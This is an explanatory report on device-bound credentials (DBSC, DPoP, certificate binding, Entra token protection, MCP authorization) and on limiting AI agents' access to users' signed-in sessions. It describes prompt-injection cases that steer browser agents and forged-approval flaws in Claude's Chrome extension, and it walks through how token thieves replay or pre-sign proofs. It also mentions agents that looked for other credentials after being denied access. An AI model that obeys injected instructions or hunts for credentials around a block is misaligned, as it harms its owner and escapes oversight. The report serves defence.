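A site that refused browsers that didn't register would lock out many of its users. If it accepts them, it can't be sure why a browser didn't register. The browser may be old, the laptop may lack a TPM, or malware may have blocked the registration.

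Signing can also fail after a session has registered. Rubery explains that Chrome may skip a refresh if the TPM is busy or the site's refresh address isn't responding. Chrome then sends the owner's request without the short-lived cookie. The W3C draft has a header that lets the browser give the reason, such as "quota_exceeded". A site shouldn't treat this header as proof, because a thief's program can send the same text.

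To avoid signing people out whenever this happens, a site can give the browser a second, long-lived cookie that isn't bound to the key. Rubery recommends still requiring the short-lived cookie for sensitive operations. On a webmail site, those operations should include reading mail. If the long-lived cookie alone could open the mailbox, or get a new short-lived cookie without a signature, a thief who copied it could get around the binding.

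A site might accept an ordinary cookie from a browser that has never registered a key, but require a signature once a session has one. A TPM fault would then occasionally force someone to log in again, which seems acceptable for a mailbox or a bank account.

According to Ackerman and colleagues, Google is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware. These would protect more people, but less well than hardware keys. An infostealer would still have to find and copy the key as well as the cookie. Chrome's early version of Token Binding made this easy by storing the key and cookie side by side.

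### Which browsers and sites use DBSC

Google released DBSC for Chrome on Windows in early 2026, but its pages give different version numbers. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives version 145, which matches the February plan. Ackerman and colleagues wrote in April that it was reaching the public in version 146. A gradual release might explain the difference. Helme, in *device bound session credentials lands in chrome on macos*, quotes Google's release notes for businesses, according to which the feature "rolls out gradually" from version 145.

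Since 28 May 2026, Google has used DBSC by default to protect Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. According to Google Workspace, this covers personal accounts and those of companies and other organisations. Neither users nor administrators can turn it off. Google accounts are an important place to start because people use them to sign in to many other sites.

Macs are further behind. According to Google's release notes, a gradual release on Macs began with Chrome 147, using the Mac's Secure Enclave in place of a TPM. Helme found that his Mac was in a control group, which Google uses for comparison, and that Chrome had turned off the part that creates the key. His site offered DBSC, but Chrome did not reply. In September, he reported that the release on Macs was still under way.

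Microsoft helped Google design the DBSC standard and tested the W3C draft in Edge in a trial that expired in October 2025. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a login company's guide last updated in October 2026, reports that Edge now lists DBSC in version 147.

Firefox and Safari users can't yet rely on the protection. In February 2026, Chromestatus recorded "no signal" from the developers of either browser's engine about whether they supported the idea. Helme wrote in June that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had last commented in 2023. According to Delitz, Apple hadn't announced a Safari version by October. Google plans to extend DBSC to Chrome on all its platforms, including Android.

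Websites also have to add DBSC themselves. Okta took part in Google's trials, but few sites outside Google are known to use DBSC for all their users. One of them is Report URI, Helme's service. It first ran the code in May 2026, offered DBSC to 1% of logins in July, and extended it to every login from 1 September. By 22 September, 67.7% of its active sessions had a bound key.

That is a high share for such a new feature, but Helme cautions that most of his users are developers and security professionals, whose browsers aren't typical. Even among them, nearly a third of sessions relied on an ordinary cookie. A site whose visitors mostly use phones or Safari would have a much lower share.

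### Whether DBSC has reduced theft

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that an early version of DBSC protected. They give no figure and don't explain how they measured the reduction. Google's February release notice and its May announcement for Google accounts don't give a figure either.

DBSC plausibly reduced session theft, because a stolen cookie that expires in minutes is worth little to a criminal who sells it days later, but the size of the reduction is hard to estimate. The protected sessions were on computers with working security hardware, which may have had fewer malware infections to begin with. Thieves may also have moved to accounts and sites without DBSC, in which case theft would have fallen more among protected sessions than overall.

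Google may already be collecting better evidence. If it assigned Macs to the control group at random, it could compare thefts from that group with thefts from Macs that have DBSC. But Google would still count only the thefts it detects, so it could miss malware that stays on the Mac and uses the session there.

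## Binding OAuth tokens to a key

DBSC works only in a browser, because the browser gets the signatures and refreshes the cookie. Many programs, such as mail programs and command-line coding agents, stop using the browser once the owner has signed in. They store an access token and send it straight to the service, so they have to do their own signing.

OAuth also often involves two servers, one that issues the token and another that accepts it. A site that uses DBSC registers the key itself and later checks it. The server that accepts an OAuth token may never have had contact with the program before, so it needs a way to determine which key to expect.

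### How DPoP works

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an OAuth extension that ties tokens to a key the program generates. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as especially useful for programs that have no login secret of their own, such as those on a user's device.

Suppose the receipts program from the earlier example runs on the owner's laptop, with permission to read mail until 10:00. With DPoP, it works like this:

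1. The program makes a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the webmail company's authorization server for tokens. It attaches a proof, which is a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The server checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token. The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number calculated from the key. The server also ties the refresh token to this key.
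4. Each time the program calls the mail service, it signs a new proof for that request and sends it with the token.
5. The mail service checks the proof and calculates the fingerprint of the public key inside it. It answers only if the result matches the fingerprint in the token.

The proof for a request at 09:20 might contain the following fields, with the values simplified here.

| Field | Value | What the mail service checks |
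|---|---|---|
| htm (method) | GET | The request uses this method, so a proof for reading can't accompany a request to send |
| htu (address) | webmail-api/messages | The request came to this address, ignoring anything after a question mark |
| iat (creation time) | 09:20:00 | The proof is recent, preferably seconds or minutes old |
| jti (identifier) | A long random value | The service hasn't already accepted a proof with this value (an optional check) |
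| ath (access token hash) | A hash of the access token | The hash matches the token in the request |
| nonce | A value the service sent earlier | The value is one the service issued recently (only if it uses nonces) |

The signature covers every field of the proof, so changing the time or address invalidates it. It doesn't cover the body of the request, so someone who intercepted a payment request with the payee in its body could keep the proof and substitute another payee. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple. They rely on HTTPS to prevent such tampering, though a service can define extra fields for the proof.

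### A stolen token on another machine

Suppose malware copies the access token at 09:20, together with the proof the program has just sent, and passes both to a thief. The private key stays on the laptop. The thief then tries four things from another machine:

1. The thief sends the token alone, as an ordinary bearer token. The mail service finds a key fingerprint in the token and refuses a request without a proof.
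2. The thief makes a new key pair and signs a proof with it. The signature is valid, but the key's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the token. The service returns an error such as "Invalid DPoP key binding".
3. The thief sends the copied proof unchanged. The service has already accepted a proof with that jti, so it refuses this one.
4. The thief changes the jti and the time. The signature no longer matches the contents, and the service refuses again.

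To get past the second refusal, the thief would need another key with the same fingerprint, which would take about 2^256 attempts to find.

The third refusal is less certain, because a service with many servers may have no shared record of the jti values it has accepted. Without one, the copied proof would work until it became too old. If the limit is one minute, the thief can use the proof until 09:21, but only for requests to the same address.

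The first refusal depends on the mail service supporting DPoP. An older service would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the stolen token. Fett and colleagues allow programs to use bound tokens at such services so that companies can upgrade one service at a time. Upgrading only the authorization server protects the refresh tokens of programs like this one, because that server checks them itself, but it doesn't protect the access tokens.

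DPoP also limits what a dishonest service can do with a token it receives in normal use. If it tries the token at a second service, that service should reject the proof because it contains the first service's address. An audience check should also prevent this, but Fett and colleagues say many organisations have found audience restrictions too cumbersome to use.

### What a hardware key prevents

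*DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), a guide from WorkOS, which sells login software, promises in its subtitle to make token theft "a non-event", but this is true only if the key is harder to copy than the token. DPoP lets developers store the key wherever they like, including in an ordinary file. The infostealer that hit OpenClaw copied such a key along with an access token, and a coding agent with a shell could do the same.

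A security chip prevents this. But DPoP requires a signature for every request and some chips sign slowly, so developers of an agent that makes thousands of requests may prefer a software key.

As with DBSC, an attacker who controls the program that uses a key can sign with it, even if the key is stored in a chip. Fett and colleagues explain that the attacker can keep creating proofs while the program is online, and can use them from the victim's device or send them to another one. An agent on the laptop may not need to access the key if it can run the receipts program and read what it downloads.

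Malware can also sign proofs dated in the future, because the program fills in the time itself. Suppose the mail service puts each message's number after the question mark in the URL, so that every message has the same htu. At 09:20, malware could sign 24,000 proofs, enough to read ten messages a second until the access token expires at 10:00. It could then send the proofs and the token to a thief and delete itself, and the thief could read the messages without the key.

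This attack doesn't require malware. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer, copies them to another machine and uses them there to avoid the bank's audit controls.

A service can prevent this with a nonce, an unpredictable value that it sends to the program. The program must include the latest nonce in its proofs, so nobody can finish a proof before the service issues that nonce. If the mail service issues a new nonce every five minutes and stops accepting the old one, proofs prepared at 09:20 fail by 09:25 at the latest. Nonces add little delay because the program can use one for many requests and the service can send the next one with an ordinary reply.

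Without nonces, the ath field still gives some protection. Malware can prepare proofs for renewing the access token, but it can't prepare proofs for using the new token, because that token doesn't exist yet. This protection disappears if the authorization server binds only the refresh token and issues ordinary bearer access tokens, as the standard permits. A thief with the refresh token and a stock of prepared proofs could then keep obtaining access tokens that work on any device. Such a server should therefore require a nonce for each renewal.

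Finally, the attacker can try to get new tokens for a different key. If the provider approves new requests without involving the user, hostile code in the program can start one in the background and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's key. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, but asking for the user's passkey before each new approval would make it much harder.

The table shows what an attacker with brief access to the laptop can do.

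| Attack | Key in a file | Key in hardware | Key in hardware, with fresh nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key and use it later | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Prepare proofs and use them later | Works | Works | Fails once the nonce changes |
| Get signatures while still on the laptop | Works | Works | Works |
| Get new tokens for the attacker's key | Works if the provider doesn't involve the user | The same | The same |

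### Certificate-bound tokens

An alternative, mutual TLS, puts the proof in the setup of the encrypted connection. On an ordinary https connection, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues use this to bind tokens in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. The authorization server ties the access token to the program's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. An organisation can issue the certificates, or a program can make its own.

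A thief who copies only the token can't use it, as with DPoP. The thief also can't reuse a copied proof or prepare one in advance, because the program's signature covers values that are new for each connection. A program that sends 100 requests over one connection signs once, compared with 100 times for DPoP.

The certificate's private key is usually in the operating system's certificate store, a file or a security chip. Here, too, malware can copy a key from a file, and an agent may be able to open connections with a key it can't copy.

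Mutual TLS requires more from the network than DPoP does. Large sites often end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. The load balancer then has to check the client's certificate or securely pass the certificate's details on. Company proxies that decrypt traffic cause a bigger problem, as they did for Token Binding. DPoP avoids the proxy problem by sending the proof in an ordinary request header.

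Mutual TLS is also awkward for people using browsers, according to Fett and colleagues. It makes most sense where one organisation controls both ends of the connection, for example when an agent in a company's data centre calls the company's own services.

### Microsoft's token protection

Microsoft Entra, a login service for organisations, has a device-binding feature called token protection. It applies to sign-in tokens, which are refresh tokens. An administrator turns it on with a Conditional Access policy, a set of rules for signing in. Entra then accepts only bound sign-in tokens from the supported applications, so a thief who copies one to another computer can't use it to get access tokens. An access token stolen directly may still work elsewhere until it expires.

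Token protection was already generally available for native applications (those installed on the device) on Windows. In August 2026, it became generally available for them on iPhones and iPads, and apparently on Macs, according to Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), part of a third-party site that tracks Microsoft's documentation. For browser applications on Windows and Macs, Microsoft offers only a preview, limited to certain web applications that use Azure Resource Manager, its cloud management service. It doesn't support browser applications on iPhones and iPads.

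For native applications, a policy can protect Exchange Online (mail), SharePoint Online (documents) and Teams. On Windows, it can also protect two remote desktop services. Windows computers must be joined to or registered with Entra. On Apple devices, Microsoft also requires its enterprise single sign-on software.

The exclusions listed in a version of Microsoft's Windows guide from before the browser preview include PowerShell modules that access SharePoint, and extensions to the Visual Studio Code editor that access Exchange or SharePoint. These tools can't sign in with bound tokens, so the policy blocks their users. A coding agent that relies on one of them to fetch a company document will fail. Blocking the agent is safer than letting it use an unprotected token, but agents have looked for other credentials when they were denied access.

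The lack of browser coverage is more serious for ordinary employees. If someone reads company mail in a browser, token protection doesn't bind that session to the device, and an infostealer could copy the cookie. Microsoft recommends token protection as one layer among several.

### Agent tools and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for giving agents tools and data. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, makes authorization optional and doesn't require key binding. A client that follows it sends its access token as a bearer token with every request, and the standards it lists as its basis include neither DPoP nor certificate-bound tokens.

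MCP does require two protections that people could mistake for key binding:

- **Audience binding.** The client must specify which MCP server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for others. A thief can still use a stolen token at the right server.
- **PKCE.** During login, the client has to show that it is the program that started the process. This protects the temporary code that the client exchanges for a token, but not the token afterwards.

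Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires secure token storage and recommends short-lived access tokens to protect against token theft. It also requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens for programs that have no secret of their own. None of these measures ties a token to one machine.

MCP servers that run on the user's machine often exchange messages with the agent directly, without HTTP. Under the MCP rules, these servers should take credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Those credentials may be API keys, which an agent with a shell may be able to read. DPoP doesn't suit connections without HTTP because its proofs refer to HTTP methods and addresses. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a form of binding that would also work without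 HTTP, but it is one engineer's draft and not an agreed standard.

MCP's maintainers plan to add DPoP. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, lists finishing the DPoP specification and spreading its use as a priority. It also notes that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The group that will do the work is still forming. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and accepted proposals must be final about two and a half months earlier, so DPoP would probably have to be ready by mid-January to be included. The roadmap does not guarantee that it will be.

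Developers who don't want to wait can add DPoP themselves. Frontegg, which sells login software, publishes an add-on that lets an MCP client create the proofs, but the proofs help only if the server checks them. Some services outside MCP already require DPoP, including the social network Bluesky, according to WorkOS.

Agents' own sign-ins need binding too. Silverfort copied Claude Code's tokens to a second Mac and they worked there, so the version it tested hadn't tied them to a key that stayed on the first Mac.

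### DBSC, DPoP and certificates compared

Where a program keeps its key matters more than how often it proves that it holds the key. DPoP requires a proof for every request, but if the key is in a file, an infostealer can copy it along with the token and use the account for as long as it can renew the token. With DBSC, the browser signs far less often, yet a copied cookie soon stops working.

Neither DPoP nor certificate binding stops a steered agent any more than DBSC does.

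| | DBSC | DPoP | Certificate binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it binds | A browser session, through a short-lived cookie | Access tokens, refresh tokens or both | Access and refresh tokens |
| Where the key lives | In the computer's security hardware, in Chrome's current version | Wherever the program stores it, from an ordinary file to a security chip | With the certificate, in a system store, a file or a security chip |
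| How often the browser or program proves it has the key | Every few minutes, when it refreshes the cookie | With every request | When it sets up each connection |
| Does it stop a copied credential? | Yes, once the cookie expires | Yes, unless the thief also has the key or usable proofs | Yes, unless the thief also has the key |
| Does it stop use on the machine? | No | No | No |
| Does it stop a steered agent? | No | No | No |

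## Keeping the agent out of the user's session

A key stored on the laptop doesn't restrict an agent that works on the same laptop, so the owner has to limit the agent's access. The owner can keep it away from signed-in browsers, hide passwords from it, require approval for its actions, or have it work under its own identity. The stricter measures also rule out some of the work people want agents to do.

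### Separate browsers and accounts

An agent in a signed-out browser has no open session to misuse. OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in 2025 with a signed-out mode, in which the agent visits sites without the owner's cookies. The attack that Brave demonstrated on Comet relied on open sessions at Perplexity and Gmail, so a signed-out agent following the same instructions would have reached two login pages.

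A signed-out agent can still compare train fares or read public documentation, but it can't fetch the owner's bank statements. It also can't do the work that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* promotes. That announcement of the extension's full release, from August 2026, presents the extension as a way to reach internal dashboards, older systems and suppliers' portals through the user's existing logins.

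Zenity Labs found no setting that keeps the extension out of the user's signed-in sessions. The user can keep it out by installing it in a new browser profile, which has its own cookies and extensions. 9to5Mac notes that Claude Code's built-in browser already uses an isolated profile.

With a separate profile, the owner can choose which sessions to expose to the agent. If the agent needs bank statements, the owner signs the profile in to the bank and no other site. A steered agent could then misuse the bank session but not the mailbox. Signing the profile in to the owner's main Google account would remove much of this protection, because the agent could use single sign-on to enter other sites, and Chrome may copy the owner's saved passwords into the profile.

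Browser profiles separate browser data, but they don't limit which files or windows a program on the computer can access. One person's profiles normally belong to the same operating-system account, so a coding agent with a shell may be able to read every profile's files, and a desktop agent can open another profile's window. A separate operating-system account is a stronger barrier because the system stops one ordinary account from reading another's private files.

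| Measure | What it puts out of reach | What work it rules out | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out mode | All the owner's open sessions, for an agent confined to that browser | Anything that needs a login | The agent logs in, or has another tool that reaches the everyday browser |
| Separate browser profile | Sessions in the everyday profile, for an agent confined to the new one | Tasks in accounts the owner hasn't opened there | A shell or desktop control in the same operating-system account |
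| Separate operating-system account | The owner's cookies, private files and key store | Work on the owner's files and open applications, unless the owner shares them | Administrator rights for the agent |
| Remote browser | The laptop's sessions and files | Work on local files, and on sites that only the laptop's network can reach | Copying the laptop's cookies to the remote browser |
| List of allowed sites | Sessions at every other site | Tasks that lead to an unlisted site | A tool that reaches the internet without using the browser |

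A list of allowed sites is most useful for narrow, repeated jobs. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, administrators of company accounts can restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular ones. An approved list is safer, because a blocklist has to include every site that could cause harm. But an approved list doesn't protect the sites on it. If the owner allows webmail, an email with injected instructions can still make the agent forward private messages.

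Software outside the model should enforce the list. In one of the extension's modes, Claude proposes a plan that names the sites it will use, and Anthropic says Claude won't visit others without asking. Borah (2026) reports in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* that the agent visited a site outside the approved plan during a test. He doesn't describe the test, and he works for a company that sells security for AI agents. He advises keeping email, cloud consoles and source code out of the agent's profile. That advice is sound for most tasks, but it doesn't help someone who wants an agent to sort their email.

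### Logging in without showing the agent the password

Some tasks need a login. If the user types a password into a chat with the agent, the model and the company that runs it can see the password. An attacker who steers the agent could also make it reveal the password. A credential manager can avoid this by filling in the login form itself.

1Password offers this for Claude on Macs. The owner first pairs Claude's desktop application with 1Password's, which checks that the application carries Anthropic's valid code signature. A login then works as follows:

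1. Claude starts a session, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request has to prove possession of them.
2. Claude asks to sign in to a site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats the request as an unverified claim and uses it only to look for matching logins.
3. The 1Password desktop application shows the owner what Claude wants. The owner can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
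4. The approved login travels in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which will fill it only into a page that matches the website saved with it.
5. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and confirms that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again.

Claude receives the name of the login, the username and the saved websites, but not the password, so it can't reveal the password to an attacker. 1Password also won't fill in the password on a convincing copy of the bank's site at another address. 1Password can fill in one-time codes too. If the owner keeps an account's code generator there, a single approval may supply both the password and the code.

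After step 5, the bank sets an ordinary session cookie and Claude is signed in to the account. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks. It protects credentials while they are stored and filled in, but the agent product's safeguards govern what the agent does after signing in. Hiding the password doesn't stop Claude from following instructions on a web page to change the owner's postal address.

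1Password discards the released credentials when the task ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first. The bank's session may last longer, so the owner should log out of the bank when the agent has finished.

The agent may also be able to read the new session's credentials. Borah says the Claude extension includes a tool for inspecting network requests that can reveal session identifiers and OAuth tokens. Hiding the password from the agent would then protect the next login but not the current session.

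### Approval prompts in the browser

An agent that has to work in a signed-in session can ask its owner before it acts. Anthropic offers three settings for this in Claude in Chrome:

- **Manually approve.** Claude asks before each action, or asks the user to approve a plan and then asks again about sensitive steps.
- **Automatically approve.** A classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Claude asks the user only when necessary.
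- **Skip all approvals.** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no program checks its actions.

Automatic approval is now the default in the newer version of the side panel. Users accept most prompts, so replacing some of them with a classifier that doesn't get tired is reasonable if it works. Anthropic tested it with attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. With the classifier and a second program that screens web pages for injected text, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all of which Anthropic considers low in severity. These are Anthropic's own results, and the company acknowledges in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that the safeguards can't eliminate the risk.

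The permissions guide also says that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to grant another program access to an account. If the extension enforces that reliably, it would interrupt the attack in which Hossen's agents clicked Approve on a consent page. The rule on purchases is less clear. The guide lists them as prohibited even if the user permits them, while the announcement of the new side panel says that Claude asks first.

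### Two reports of forged approvals

A prompt protects the owner only if other software can't answer it. In 2026, two groups of researchers found that other browser extensions could trigger actions in Claude's extension as if the user had asked for them.

LayerX found that Claude's extension accepted instructions from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which program had sent them. Another extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore send it instructions through the site. In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email and copied code from a private repository. The other extension could also confirm actions in the user's place, because Claude's extension didn't firmly tie each approval to a particular action. LayerX reported the finding to Anthropic on 27 April and published it in May.

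Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these instructions. The version it released on 6 May kept that part but added approval steps. LayerX found that another extension could still skip those steps by starting Claude in the mode that doesn't ask for approval, even if the user had chosen to be asked.

Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Claude for Chrome Flaw* (2026). An attacker could no longer write the instructions, but three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. In July, the security company Manifold Security reported that another extension could still start them, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a person or a program had clicked.

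The task ran silently only if the user had turned approvals off. Otherwise, the user had to approve it before Claude read anything. Manifold found a related weakness in how the extension turned approvals off, though an outsider could have exploited it only through another flaw.

Manifold had reported both problems to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report about clicks because it was already tracking the underlying fault under the earlier case, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other, saying that only its own extension used the setting, for tasks the user had already agreed to run unattended. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quotes Manifold's finding from July that "the code is unchanged in the latest version". The Hacker News inspected that version, 1.0.80, confirmed both faults and found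 no fix as of 14 July.

It is uncertain whether the flaws are now fixed. Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105, dated 4 November 2026, so Anthropic has released many updates since. Borah wrote in September that the flaw LayerX found was fixed, but he cited only the partial fix from May. Anthropic's August announcement mentions neither report. *Claude Chrome Extension Flaw* (Blake, 2026) found no public reports of criminals using the July flaw as of 16 July.

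Until Anthropic confirms a fix, users can choose manual approval and remove other extensions that have access to claude.ai. Both steps are worth taking anyway, because an extension with that access can read the user's conversations.

### Where to check an approval

In both reports, the software accepted an approval without being able to verify that it came from the user. Borah calls an approval that software can supply "a logging feature, not a control". Adding another prompt doesn't solve the problem if a program can answer that one too.

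The software that carries out an action should therefore verify that a person approved it, that the approval covers this action, and that nobody has used the approval before. LayerX recommends single-use approvals tied to specific actions. If the user approves sending one email to an accountant, another program can't use that approval to share a file.

1Password is designed on the assumption that any extension might try to contact it. It rejects requests that don't prove possession of a session's keys, and it asks for approval in its desktop application instead of on the web page. It also removes its buttons from any tab the agent is controlling, so the agent can't click them. 1Password acknowledges that a malicious program with the user's rights could still interfere. A desktop agent might also be able to click the approval in the user's place.

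Using a separate device avoids that weakness, for example when a bank shows the payee on the customer's phone. The service can also compare a request with the user's task, as in Hossen's experiment, where software on the laptop can't alter the check.

In *ThisBash Escape* (2026), Weizman argues that a signed-in web session doesn't prove the user authorised a command on their computer. Weizman makes this argument after finding a flaw in a Claude feature that Anthropic said it would retire.

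### An identity for the agent

When an agent uses the owner's session, the service has only one identity to check and record. The alternative is a token that identifies both the owner and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way to issue one.

Suppose the laptop's owner wants an agent to read receipts in their webmail. The exchange could work like this:

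1. The agent's software gets a token that identifies the owner and another that identifies the agent.
2. It sends both to the webmail company's authorization server and asks for permission to read mail.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this owner. The owner's token can include a claim, may_act, that names who is allowed to.
4. The server issues a new access token. Its subject is the owner, and its actor claim, act, names the agent. The server limits the token to reading mail for ten minutes.
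5. The mail service checks the new token, answers the request and records both names.

RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token names only the owner and the service can't detect the agent. The standard permits both, so using token exchange doesn't by itself make the agent visible to the service.

If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the server can nest one actor claim inside another. The outer claim names the current agent, and the inner one names the agent before it. Services may base decisions on the current actor but must treat earlier ones as information only.

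The difference is visible in the mail service's log. In this example, a note injected into an email makes the agent try to add a forwarding rule at 10:05.

| Time | What happens | Log entry if the agent shares the owner's session | Log entry if the agent has a delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The owner reads a message | user-24817, session 61: read message | user-24817, session 61: read message |
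| 10:04 | The agent reads a receipt | user-24817, session 61: read message | user-24817 through receipts-agent, token 902: read message |
| 10:05 | The agent tries to add a forwarding rule | user-24817, session 61: added forwarding rule | user-24817 through receipts-agent, token 902: refused, outside scope |

With the shared session, the three log entries look alike, so an investigator can't tell who added the rule, even if the owner honestly denies it. If the agent uses a delegated token instead, the investigator can find everything it did, and the company can cancel token 902 without signing the owner out.

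The service refused the request at 10:05 because the token didn't permit changes to settings, not because of the agent's name. If the token had allowed them, the service would have added the rule and recorded the agent as the actor, but the log still wouldn't have shown who wrote the injected note.

Delegation also has to replace the agent's access to the owner's session. If the agent can still use the owner's browser, it can add the rule there after the token fails, and the log will again name only the owner. Agents have already looked for other credentials after losing access. A delegated token therefore works best when the agent runs in a separate browser profile or operating-system account.

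Most of this technology exists, but there is no agreed way for services and agents to use it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OIDC, argues that agents should act under explicit delegated authority and not impersonate users. It finds existing standards adequate for simple cases inside one organisation. The harder cases involve agents that work across organisations, keep working after the user has left, or pass tasks to other agents.

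The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, has received several proposals. *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, a draft first submitted in 2025, would name the agent on the user's consent page and in the resulting token. The IETF's OAuth group has adopted a different draft that would let an employer's identity provider decide which applications may connect to one another on an employee's behalf. The employer could then withdraw an agent's access from one place, instead of relying on each employee's consent.

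In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper concentrated on agents inside organisations, where one employer can set the rules for both the agent and the service. When a person's own agent visits a bank, a shop and an airline, no employer can make those companies agree on the rules.

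### How websites recognise agents

A website can't issue an agent its own token unless it can identify the visitor as an agent. Each request from a browser includes a user-agent string that names the browser and its version. An agent could put its own name there, but the string is plain text, so any program can copy another's.

Signed requests are harder to fake. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth, formed in 2025, is working on a standard for them:

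1. The company that operates the agent makes a key pair and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The agent's requests include a signature that covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A thief can't use the signature at another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which worked in a hosted browser, signed its requests in a similar way when it launched in 2025.

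Hosted browsers suit this method because the operator can keep the private key on its own servers. The key is harder to protect when the agent runs on the user's laptop, because other programs there might copy it. A valid signature shows which company's agent sent a request, but not which user the agent works for or what that user asked it to do. An unsigned request might come from a person, or from an agent whose operator prefers not to identify it.

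Operators have a reason to prefer that, because a site that recognises agents can also block them. A bank could use the signature to ask for a passkey before an agent changes an address, and a shop could use it to block a competitor's assistant.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The main question in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity was whether a site may keep out an agent that its customers have let in. Perplexity's Comet assistant could browse and buy in Amazon customers' password-protected accounts at their request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against unauthorised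 access to computers, and a similar California law.

Amazon argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough, because the computers belong to Amazon. It said the assistant broke its terms of service by not identifying itself. Amazon also said Comet made shopping worse and created privacy risks, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, then resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In April, Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of both laws, according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026).

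Perplexity answered publicly in November 2025 that an assistant acting for a customer has the customer's permissions and doesn't need to identify itself separately. It accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

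On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, cancelled the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on how the Act applies to AI agents. The judges held that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably doesn't access them.

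The judges' reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the assistant can't operate wholly independently, because it relies on both the customer's direction and the servers' instructions.

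According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether an agent's maker could be liable on other legal grounds. The case returned to the lower court, and Amazon said it remained confident and was considering its next steps.

An agent that buys what the customer asked for hasn't hijacked the session, so the ruling doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. The court's description of the agent as a tool that follows the customer's direction fits less well if the agent orders something the customer never wanted or follows a stranger's note. Amazon would then have a good security reason to identify the agent. Amazon also runs its own shopping assistant, so identifying agents could help it exclude a competitor.
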